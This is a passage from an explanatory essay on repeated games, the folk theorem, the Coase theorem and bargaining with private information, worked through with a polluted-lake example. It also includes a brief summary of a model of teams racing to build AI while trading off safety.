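Most long relationships have no known last round. The usual model is an endless game in which players multiply each future payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each round they wait. The factor covers both impatience and the chance that the game will stop. If an owner values a dollar next month at 99 cents today, and there is a 10% chance each month that the lake will dry up, δ is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

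Suppose all players follow a trigger strategy, which means that they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for ever. With the usual names for the payoffs (R for mutual cooperation, T for defecting alone and P for mutual defection), a player who always cooperates gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P from then on, which is worth

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or

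δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the card game, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. On the lake, where R is $700, T is $999 and P is zero, it is 299/999, or about 0.30. This is low enough that patient owners would do better to keep their filters on even if the lake had a 65% chance of closing each month.

The threat is also credible, because once somebody has cheated, each owner expects all the others to pollute, and the best reply is to pollute as well.

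The pact doesn't have to include everyone. If K owners agree to filter for as long as all K of them do, each earns K − 300 dollars a month, and one who cheats earns K − 1 dollars once and nothing afterwards. The threshold for δ is therefore 299/(K − 1). With 500 members, δ must be at least 0.60. With 301 members, the smallest group that gains by filtering, δ must be at least 0.997, because each member has only $1 a month to lose.

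So the inevitability claim can be false of a repeated game even if it is true of every round taken separately. If the owners are patient enough, not every equilibrium is bad. But universal pollution is still an equilibrium, because if the other owners will never filter, whatever anyone does, a filter costs its owner a net $299 and doesn't change what the others do later.

### What the folk theorem does and doesn't rule out

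The trigger strategy is one case of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anybody published it. Three terms are needed to state it:

- A combination of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes of the one-round game.
- A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player in one round, if the player responds as well as possible.
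- A player's average payoff is (1 − δ) times the discounted sum of that player's payoffs, so that 3 in every round averages 3.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, the theorem is that for any feasible combination that gives every player more than their minmax payoff, there is an equilibrium of the endless game with exactly those average payoffs, as long as the players are patient enough. (If they can't all observe the same random draw, such as a public lottery, some combinations are only possible approximately.)

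In the proof, the players follow a plan that produces the chosen payoffs, and if one deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff forever. A patient player loses more from this punishment than they gain from deviating once. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than the minmax payoff, because the player could do better by playing a best response in every round.

On the lake, the other 999 owners can hurt one owner most by polluting. That owner's best response is to pollute too and earn nothing, so the minmax payoff is zero. If the owners are patient enough, they could therefore settle on an average profit of $700 each, $350, or even $1. They could also let one owner pollute forever and earn $999 while the rest earn $699.

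The proof relies on punishments that players might not carry out, because holding someone to their minmax payoff may hurt the punishers more than the culprit. Game theorists therefore prefer a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains a best reply after any history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows the equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that the theorem still holds under this stricter standard for two players. They punish each other for a limited number of rounds, and restart the punishment if either one shirks. For three or more players, the theorem holds if the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The players can then reward each punisher afterwards without giving the culprit the same reward.

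The theorem can fail without such a condition. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose heads or tails. Each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4.

At least two of the three players must each play the same action with probability at least 1/2, so the remaining player can match both with probability at least 1/4. Let α be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player who takes this chance expects at least 1/4 now and at least α afterwards, so α ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δα, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/4. The players can't credibly threaten anything worse, because their interests are identical and one of them can always choose an action with an expected payoff of at least 1/4.

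Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, replace the dimension condition with a weaker one. It requires only that no two players have equivalent preferences, meaning that no two rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way. The lake example easily meets this condition because each owner would like to be the only one without a filter.

### A trap that exists only because of repetition

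Repetition can't push the fish farmers below what they would earn by always polluting, because that is already their minmax payoff. In other games, repetition can leave everyone much worse off than in a single round.

*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, a forum post, describes an example that Jessica Taylor devised in 2023. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that they can set from 30 to 100. The temperature in the prison, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible.

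In a single round, each prisoner's dominant choice is 30, because turning a dial down by one degree lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree, whatever the others do. If all of them choose 30, they get the best outcome available.

In the endless game, however, the prisoners can also be stuck at 99 degrees forever. Taylor's rule is that everyone sets their dial to 99, unless somebody went below the required setting in the last round, in which case everyone must choose 100. A prisoner who chooses less than 100 in a punishment round therefore brings on another one.

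| Required setting | Temperature if everyone obeys | Temperature if one prisoner chooses 30 | Relief now | Extra heat next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.30 | 0.70 | 1 |

A prisoner who disobeys in an ordinary round gains 0.69 degrees now and loses 1 degree in the next round, which isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 0.69. In a punishment round, the gain is 0.70 degrees, so δ has to be at least 0.70. If no single departure from the rule is worthwhile, no series of departures is either, so the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any δ of 0.70 or more.

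The post uses a harsher rule, under which everyone chooses 100 forever after a single departure. This is an equilibrium for patient prisoners, but the threat isn't credible, because each prisoner does better to choose 30 if the others are going to choose 100 whatever happens. The table shows that punishing those who fail to punish can solve this problem, since the prospect of returning to 99 is enough to make everyone join in the punishment. One reader who noticed the problem argued that such punishment couldn't work, because a prisoner who always chooses 30 never suffers more than 99.3 degrees.

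No equilibrium can be hotter than 99.3 degrees, because any prisoner can keep the temperature at or below that by choosing 30, even if all the others choose 100.

All the prisoners have identical payoffs, which violates both the dimension condition and the weaker one. But both conditions are sufficient for the theorem, not always necessary. Abreu and colleagues prove that the weaker condition is necessary in games where no combination of choices holds two players to their minimum at once. In the prison, if everyone chooses 100, nobody can get below 99.3 alone, so all hundred prisoners are held to their minimum at once. In the game of heads and tails, one of the three players can always do better than their minimum.

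Less extreme versions need much less patience. Suppose the required setting is 90 instead of 99, and the punishment is still one round at 100. A prisoner who disobeys gains at most 0.70 degrees and then suffers 10 degrees of extra heat, so a δ of 0.07 is enough. Prisoners who hardly care about the future could be stuck at 90 degrees, though they would be too impatient to keep a lake clean.

Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks works in the same way. Citizens obey, and help to kill anyone who doesn't, because the others would otherwise kill them too. A reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* pointed out that both arrangements last because people who fail to punish others are punished themselves.

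The folk theorem also requires that every citizen in Alexander's story prefer a life with shocks to death. The worst the other citizens can do to somebody is kill them, so anyone without this preference will disobey whatever the threat.

### Would anyone end up there?

Many readers found the prison absurd, and several of their objections are good. The most obvious is that nothing explains how the prisoners came to follow such a rule. One reader suggested that the place was once freezing, so people made a rule to keep the dials high, and the rule survived after the climate changed because nobody could discuss it. Some taboos may have persisted this way, but the story relies on facts that aren't part of the game.

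The equilibrium at 99 degrees is also fragile. If two prisoners set their dials to 30 for good, the temperature can't exceed 98.6, even if the other 98 punish them forever. Both are better off than before, and neither has any reason to turn their dial back up. In the lake example, by contrast, at least 301 owners must stop polluting to be better off in a single month than if everyone polluted, and each of them would rather let the others do it.

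But at 90 degrees, if punishment is permanent, it takes 15 prisoners to do better than they would by following the rule. This milder trap is more worrying than the one at 99, since it takes less patience to sustain and more people to escape. The shock country may be even harder to leave, because its punishment falls on the rebels and harms the others relatively little.

A commenter on the post ran a small simulation in which each prisoner followed one of four strategies: always 30, always 100, a random setting, or the rule that keeps everybody at 99. In each step, every prisoner had a one-in-eight chance of choosing a strategy again, favoring those that had brought better results. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps.

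This is some evidence that simple learners wouldn't fall into the trap. However, the prisoners started with randomly chosen strategies, so the simulation doesn't show whether they would escape if they all began by following the rule. Another reader asked about that, and about a less extreme temperature, but nobody reported an answer.

A further objection is that people can renegotiate. After one prisoner disobeys, a round at 100 degrees hurts everyone, so the prisoners would all gain by agreeing to skip it. If they expect to skip the punishment every time, they have no reason to stay at 99.

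This applies to cooperation as well. Once an owner cheats, the trigger strategy requires a thousand farms to give up $700 a month forever. The owners would all rather forgive the cheat and keep cooperating, but if everyone expects forgiveness, every owner will cheat.

Two players can avoid this problem by using a punishment that benefits the victim. In the card game, suppose a player who defects must then cooperate for one round while the other defects. The cheat gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so cheating isn't worthwhile if δ is at least 2/3. A cheat who defects again during the punishment round gets 1 instead of 0, but must still take the punishment in the next round, which is worse overall if δ is above 1/3. The victim gets 5 during the punishment, so wouldn't agree to skip it.

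The fish farmers can't do the same with filters alone. Whenever one of the other 999 owners stops filtering to punish a cheat, that owner saves $300, but the 999 together lose $999. They need a sanction that costs them less, such as a fine.

### When nobody can see who cheated

The owners also need to know that somebody has cheated. On Alexander's lake, one unfiltered farm lowers everybody's income by $1 a month. If income depended only on filters, all the owners could work out from their own income how many filters were missing.

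Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which players learn only whether everyone cooperated. This yes-or-no answer can support cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection changes it to no. But if each player sometimes defects by mistake, the answer in a large group is almost always no, whatever any one player does. For example, if each of a thousand filters has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given month, the chance that they all work is about 1 in 23,000.

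The owners could allow for accidents by ignoring small drops in income. Economists often model cartels in this way, following a 1984 paper by Green and Porter. In these models, the firms can't see each other's sales, so they start a price war when the market price falls too low. It is hard to find a cutoff that deters cheating without constantly setting off price wars by accident.

To see how hard this is on the lake, suppose the weather shifts all the farms' incomes together from month to month, with a standard deviation of $50. The owners agree to filter until income falls below some cutoff, and then to pollute forever. One cheat lowers income by $1, which raises the chance of falling below the cutoff by at most 0.8 percentage points. With a δ of 0.99, the owners' best cutoff is about $87 below the average. Even then, the added risk of ending the pact costs a cheating owner less than $25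 in expectation, while cheating saves $299.

More patience helps only a little. With a δ of 0.9999, owners care almost nine-tenths as much about income a century from now as about income today. They can use a lower cutoff, which bad weather alone rarely triggers, but a single cheat rarely triggers it either. The deterrent rises only to about $44. A shorter punishment would deter even less.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general result of this kind for games in which each player's behaviour is subject to independent noise. If punishments fall on everyone alike, cooperation in a large group requires patience that grows exponentially with its size. They conclude that large groups can't rely on collective punishment under any reasonable assumptions.

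Other kinds of punishment don't necessarily help if the signals are poor. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, consider any scheme of rewards and punishments based on noisy signals. Suppose that one player's action can change the probability of any signal, or set of signals, by at most γ, and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Then no player can ever be giving up more than

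γδ/(1 − δ)

in the current round for the sake of the future. (Their full theorem also covers signals whose probabilities change by a small percentage.) On the lake, payoffs range from −$299 to $999, and γ is about 0.008 with the weather as before. For owners with a δ of 0.9, the limit comes to $93 a month. Since filtering means giving up $299, none of them would filter with certainty in any month, however clever the scheme.

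At a δ of 0.99, the same formula gives more than $1,000, so it no longer rules anything out. This reflects a tension between two groups of theorems. In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a folk theorem for noisy but sufficiently rich public signals, with a fixed number of players who become ever more patient. Pai and colleagues hold patience fixed and let the number of players grow, which shrinks the set of equilibria of the repeated game to those of a single round.

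Real groups have a fixed size and fixed patience, so neither limit settles what happens to them. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore vary both, along with how much information the signals carry about players' actions. Cooperation is impossible if the information per player is much smaller than 1 − δ. If it is somewhat larger than 1 − δ and comes from random inspections of individual players, a folk theorem holds again.

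The fish farmers could also inspect a few farms each month and expel any owner without a filter. For an owner with a δ of 0.99, the future profits from a clean lake are worth $69,300. The risk of losing them outweighs the $299 gained by going without a filter if the chance of an inspection is at least 0.43%, so inspecting five of the thousand farms each month is enough. If the same owners could only watch their own incomes, they couldn't come close to supporting cooperation.

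Large groups that do cooperate seem to work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel with more than 7,000 members. It monitors each member's sales, and it can search rule-breakers' premises, impound their syrup, fine them and eventually seize their farms. Fear of starting a price war doesn't seem to be why members limit their sales.

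Inspections help only if the group can hurt a cheat more than it hurts everyone else. In earlier work, Sugaya and Wolitzky study large groups that may contain a few people who always defect. If the others can't hold those people to less than the average payoff, ordinary players prefer to behave like them, and everyone defects. The lake has this problem without expulsion or fines, because an owner without a filter always earns $300 more than one with a filter. If each owner has a 1% chance of being someone who always pollutes, a pact that ends at the first missing filter will almost certainly end in its first month.

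### Finding an equilibrium and getting it started

The folk theorem gives players a huge choice of equilibria, but finding even one can be hard. An efficient method exists for two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) shows that for three or more, finding any equilibrium of a repeated game, even approximately, is as hard as finding one in a one-round game with one player fewer. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for every game.

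The proof adds a "kibitzer" to an ordinary game. In each round, the kibitzer picks one of the players and names a different action. That player then pays the kibitzer whatever the action would have gained them, or receives whatever it would have lost them. The kibitzer can always expect to at least break even, and profits whenever a player has missed a better reply. Since the payments cancel out and no player can be forced below zero, everyone must average exactly zero in equilibrium. Players therefore can't use the rewards and punishments that the folk theorem relies on. The original players have to play an equilibrium of their own game in each round, so solving the repeated game would also solve the original one.

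Borgs and colleagues also show that with three or more players, it can be hard to work out how severely the others can punish somebody. These results are about the hardest games, so they hardly matter on the lake, where "never filter" and "filter until somebody cheats" are both obvious strategies. In more complicated situations, people who can't find an equilibrium have no particular reason to be in one, so the results cast doubt on whether people will reach any equilibrium, good or bad.

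Even if everyone knows which equilibrium they want, each player has to believe that the others will try for it. An owner who filters in the first month and finds that somebody else didn't has lost $299. If everyone else filtered too, the owner earns $700 a month from then on. With a δ of 0.9, filtering is worth trying if there is at least a 4.7% chance that all the others will filter.

This is harder than it sounds because group size matters, as it did in the minimum-effort experiments. If the other 999 decide independently, each must be about 99.7% likely to filter.

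*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) describes an experiment on this problem. Subjects played repeated social dilemmas in which a group succeeded only if everyone cooperated, and the experimenters varied the cost of cooperating and the number of players. The chance that a group starts out cooperating is the individual cooperation rate raised to the power of the group's size. If 95% of people are willing to cooperate at first, 90% of pairs will succeed, but only 60% of groups of ten and practically no group of a thousand. The fish farmers would have a better chance with a pact that tolerates some holdouts, though its members would need more patience to keep it.

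## Private information and binding agreements

Suppose a court will now enforce any contract the fish farmers sign. If all thousand owners sign a contract to filter, each earns $700 a month instead of nothing, and anyone who disconnects a filter must pay damages. They would then seem to have no reason to stay at an outcome they all dislike.

Ronald Coase made this argument about neighbours in his 1960 essay *The Problem of Social Cost*. In one of his examples, which Teaching American History reprints, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the cattle-raiser $30 and destroy $50 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, the steer isn't worth keeping. If the cattle-raiser doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer $40 to have the steer given up, and both are better off. The cattle-raiser gives up the steer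 under either rule, although the rule determines who pays whom.

Coase assumed that the pricing system works without cost. FindLaw quotes a broader version of the Coase theorem, in which bargaining corrects every misallocation of resources if people are rational, transactions cost nothing and no law impedes bargaining. Medema (2020) notes that some economists accept versions of the theorem that others consider demonstrably false. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) count six environmental textbooks that treat the theorem as a curiosity with little practical value and eight that view it more favourably.

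If an outcome is strictly Pareto-dominated, there is by definition a deal that everyone would prefer. If the players can pay each other, any outcome with less than the highest possible total payoff is Pareto-dominated, which is why a fifth of a cent was enough to keep the tenth person on the shared connection. So anyone who claims that a bad outcome is inevitable has to explain what stops the players from making a deal. Dasdan's "enforcement difficulty" and Alexander's "insufficient coordination" don't explain this.

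### When neither side knows what the other would accept

The farmer and the cattle-raiser knew what the steer was worth to each other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that bargaining can fail without such knowledge. Their theorem has these conditions:

- One seller owns a single object that one buyer might want. Both try to maximise their average profit in money.
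- Each knows only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some range.
- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance who values the object more.
- Either person can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody else adds any money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

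The theorem covers every procedure because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could ask both people for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Lying would only make the mediator act for a person in a way that person could have acted in the original procedure, where it would not have helped them. Neither can therefore gain by lying if the other is honest, so it is enough to study plans in which honesty is an equilibrium.

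Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of $100. If trade happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, a buyer with value v gets it with probability v. A buyer whose value is higher by a small amount ε could pretend it was v and earn εv more on average than the first buyer. To keep buyers honest, expected profit must therefore rise with v at the rate v, so it must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. The same reasoning gives the seller at least 1/6. Honest trade therefore requires average profits of at least 1/3 in total, but perfect trade creates an average gain of only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply at least the other 1/6.

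Without an outsider, some worthwhile trades must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible plan trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. If d is the difference between the values, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1,

which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. Under this plan, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least at stake.

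A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game, a seller with value v₁ asks for ⅔v₁ + ¼, and a buyer with value v₂ offers ⅔v₂ + 1/12. A seller who values the object at $40 asks for $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33. They don't trade, though any price between $40 and $60 would have suited both. If they could always reopen the talks, they would have bargained differently from the start, and the theorem also covers that procedure.

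The same arithmetic applies to pollution. If only a factory knows what a filter would cost it, and only the fishery downstream knows what clean water is worth to it, no procedure can guarantee that the filter is installed exactly when clean water is worth more than the filter costs. This result is stronger than a claim about every equilibrium of a single game, because it holds for every game they could use to bargain. But the loss is modest. With values spread evenly, two people can secure more than four-fifths of the possible gains, whereas the owners on Alexander's lake lose all of them.

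The result also depends on the theorem's conditions. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's counterexample, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an object's value in money doesn't depend on its owner's wealth. They find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences don't respond too strongly to their private information. They also cite many studies in which trade becomes almost efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extends the analysis to several assets with different owners, where only the high value of completing a set can overcome the cost of getting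 people to take part.

### Efficiency among the plans people could carry out

Someone with Alexander's "god's-eye-view" would know both values and could always tell whether a trade was worthwhile, but none of the people bargaining has that view. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) therefore compares standards of efficiency that differ in whether they measure welfare before or after people learn their private information, and in whether they account for people's incentives to lie. A plan is incentive-efficient if no other plan that gives people reason to be honest would be better for everyone.

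Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, illustrates this with an object worth either $0 or $80 to its owner and either $20 or $100 to a buyer, with equal odds. Trade is worthwhile unless the owner values the object at $80 and the buyer values it at $20. An owner who values it at $0 or a buyer who values it at $100 is eager to trade, and the other types are reluctant.

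Suppose a mediator always sets the price halfway between the reported values. An eager owner who tells the truth gets $10 from a reluctant buyer or $50 from an eager one, an average of $30. If the same owner claims a value of $80, only an eager buyer will buy, but the price is $90 and the owner's average rises to $45, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

The mediator can fix this by making it less profitable to claim reluctance. When only one side is eager, the deal goes ahead with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager side $20 and the reluctant side nothing. An eager owner now expects $33.33 whether or not they tell the truth. A worthwhile trade still falls through in one case out of twelve, but no plan that keeps both sides honest can lower that chance. Before they learn their values, the owner and buyer each expect $16.67, compared with $17.50 if every worthwhile trade happened.

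By Holmstrom and Myerson's standard, the missing 83 cents are not a trap, because no available plan would recover them for both people. But the two can still get stuck in a worse arrangement than their private information makes necessary. If they keep the halfway price, in one equilibrium eager traders claim to be reluctant 60% of the time. An eager trader then expects $18 and a reluctant one $2. Another of Myerson's honest plans gives them $28.13 and $3.13, so both would prefer it whatever their values are.

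Timing matters as well. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how private information interacts with the moment at which people commit themselves. Go back to the case where both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose the buyer and seller sign a contract before they know their values. The object will go to whoever reports the higher value, and the buyer will pay

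1/4 + (v₂² − v₁²)/2

whether or not it changes hands. Honesty is then an equilibrium, every worthwhile trade happens, and each side expects a profit of 1/12 when signing. But a buyer who later finds that the object is worthless to them expects to lose 1/12, and would back out if the court allowed it. The same two people can therefore avoid the loss completely if they bind themselves early enough.

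Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which people who already know their values all reject an incentive-efficient rule in favour of another. They call a rule durable if it can resist such a rejection, and prove that some incentive-efficient rules are durable.

Coase's claim that the law affects only who pays also fails in Myerson's example. If the other person starts out owning the object, trade is worthwhile only when the owner values it at $20 and the buyer values it at $80. At a fixed price of $50, both accept in exactly that case. Whether people can reach the efficient outcome therefore depends on who owns what at the start.

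### A race in which knowing more raises the risk

Private information makes it harder to strike a deal, but if nobody is going to strike one, ignorance can be safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first powerful AI, though they say the model also suits other technology races. It makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random and evenly from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
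- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
- With probability s, the winner's project succeeds. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

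| μ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first two rows, the risk rises with each piece of information. Teams that know nothing see an equal chance of winning and gain little by cutting corners. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take more risks, but this leads to disaster only if every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger and safer team wins. If teams know everyone's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A team that leads by Δ can't maintain a safety level above Δ/e, because its rival would then gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

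Armstrong and colleagues point out the exception in the last row. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

Suppose e is 0.5 and both teams know that one of them leads by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster and gives expected payoffs of 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the other team. If both chose full safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.5. But then the weaker team could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.8, so the teams need a binding agreement to maintain full safety.

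They don't need to know each other's capabilities to see that a deal would help, because full safety is at least as good for both teams whatever those capabilities are. They do need a way to check each other's safety. The model leaves out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a way out. They also warn that if teams hide their capabilities to lower the risk, this secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement may need. (If e is 1, the losing team gets nothing either way, so it has no reason of its own to sign.)

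### Staying away from the negotiations

Even if the owners know everything about each other, some may prefer not to negotiate. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) argues that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then the participants bargain with each other, as Coase assumed.

Suppose the fish farmers hold a meeting where those present can sign a binding contract. If M owners attend and M is at least 301, they all agree to filter and earn M − 300 dollars each, while the owners who stayed home earn M dollars each. If fewer attend, filters aren't worth their cost to those present, so nobody filters and everyone earns nothing.

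Full attendance isn't an equilibrium, because an owner who stays at home earns $999 instead of $700. Attendance of exactly 301 is an equilibrium, because any attendee who left would ruin the contract and lose $1. The owners together then earn about $211,000 a month, less than a third of what they could. Zero attendance is also an equilibrium, because one owner attending alone can't achieve anything.

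If it costs $2 to attend, the equilibrium with 301 owners disappears too, leaving only the one in which nobody attends. Dixit and Olson similarly find outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their model of a public good, but even very small transaction costs destroy the efficient equilibrium. So a court that enforces contracts can add a better equilibrium in the lake example, but it doesn't remove the bad one. Dixit and Olson conclude that restoring efficiency takes a kind of coercion.

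Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, consider two objections. The first is that the example doesn't meet Coase's condition of clear property rights, because nobody owns a good that everyone can use for free. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why people couldn't coordinate on them. Ellingsen and Paltseva respond with an example in which property rights are clear and no equilibrium is efficient.

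Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good one together, each gains 8. Suppose instead that one family refuses to contribute and plans to buy access after the other lays a cable. If they split the gain from access equally, the family that lays the cable ends up with 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from a good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from a poor one. It therefore lays the poor one, and the family that refused gains 10.

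| | Family B joins | Family B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Family A joins | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| Family A stays out | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |

In both pure-strategy equilibria, one family joins and the other stays out, so they get the poor cable and a total payoff of 15 instead of 16. No other cell of the table is better for both, because the family that stays out prefers 10 to 8. The outcome is Pareto-dominated only because the families could buy the good cable and split the total differently, say 5.5 and 10.5 instead of 5 and 10.

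The example depends on the assumption that a family refusing to negotiate also can't make an offer of its own. This is debatable, as Ellingsen and Paltseva admit, because such a family might do well to offer a small contribution towards the better cable.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory. Their subjects fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts.

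Private information makes voluntary participation even harder, because people can understate how much they want a public good. *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods* (Bierbrauer, 2009) cites earlier research showing that efficient outcomes are impossible if everyone must be free to opt out. Governments usually solve this by taxing people whether or not they value the good.

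### Promises to pay

People who want others to cooperate can promise to pay them for it. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies games in which players announce binding payments that depend on what everyone does, and then play. It shows that these promises don't always lead to an efficient outcome, even when players have complete information and contracts cost nothing.

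In the original card game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the players seem to solve the problem if each promises to pay 2 for the other's cooperation. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 from the game, but pays 2 and receives no payment, which leaves 3, the same as for cooperating.

But Row can do better by announcing something else:

1. Row will return any payment from Column.
2. Row will pay Column 6 if Row cooperates.
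3. Row will pay Column 1.10 if Row defects and Column cooperates.

The second promise guarantees that Row will defect. Column then gets 1.10 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Column cooperates. Row ends up with 3.90 instead of 3.

Column can use the same trick. Whatever promises they have made, either player can secure 3.90 by changing their own, but they can't both have 3.90 because the highest possible total is 6. So no pair of definite promises is an equilibrium, and the players can only choose their promises at random.

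This reverses if the sucker's payoff is −1 instead of 0. Row then has to pay Column 2.10 to cooperate alone, which leaves Row with 2.90. The trick is no longer profitable, so promising 2 for cooperation is an equilibrium. Side payments also remove the mutual defection equilibrium, because either player can get almost 3 with the right promises, and only mutual cooperation gives both players that much.

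One player's promises are less effective in larger groups. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support an efficient outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. One player can't upset that outcome, because they can't undo what the others have promised each other. For the same reason, one player can't break up the bad equilibrium, so it survives too. If the lake owners could make side payments, either outcome would be possible.

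### Promises that depend on other promises

Players can also commit to cooperate only if the others have made the same commitment. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) has each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose Row submits a program that cooperates if Column's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Column submits the same program, both get 3. Column gets at most 1 from any other program, because Row's program then defects. Both players submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once.

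This removes the need for a long future, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Column's program always defects, Row can't do better than to submit one that always defects too. Cooperation between identical programs is also fragile, because two players who wrote the same rule in slightly different words would defect against each other.

Conditional promises can be circular. If Row promises to do whatever Column does, and Column promises to do the opposite of Row, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010), in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, design commitments that avoid this problem. They show that these commitments let two players reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff. Each player can also decline to commit and play the ordinary game. Mutual defection in the card game gives both players their minmax payoff, so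 it is still an equilibrium. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result shows that a good outcome is possible but gives players no reason to expect it.

Alexander Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, from *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), removes the bad equilibrium. In an ordinary assurance contract, people agree to contribute only if enough others do, and otherwise get their money back. Signing is safe, but it gains them nothing if nobody else signs. Tabarrok adds a bonus for those who sign a contract that fails.

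Suppose an entrepreneur offers the fish farmers a contract that takes effect only if all thousand sign. If it does, each farmer installs a filter and pays the entrepreneur $10 a month. If it doesn't, the entrepreneur pays $5 to everyone who signed.

| | All the others sign | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $690 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

Signing is dominant, so everyone signs. The entrepreneur earns $10,000 a month and never pays the bonus. Without the bonus, the $5 in the table would be zero, and everyone refusing would also be an equilibrium.

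The contract is fragile because everyone has to sign. If each owner has a 1% chance of refusing out of stubbornness, somebody almost certainly will, and the entrepreneur will lose nearly $5,000. A lower quorum solves that problem but brings back free riding. If the contract takes effect with 500 signatures, exactly 500 owners sign in an equilibrium without randomising. They earn $190 each, while the other 500 still pollute and earn $500 each. The bonus still rules out universal pollution, because whenever fewer than 500 owners would sign, one more gains by signing.

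The entrepreneur also has to know roughly what clean water is worth to the owners, and the owners have to believe that the entrepreneur can pay the bonus. Somebody then has to make sure that owners who signed keep their filters on.

### Commons that users govern themselves

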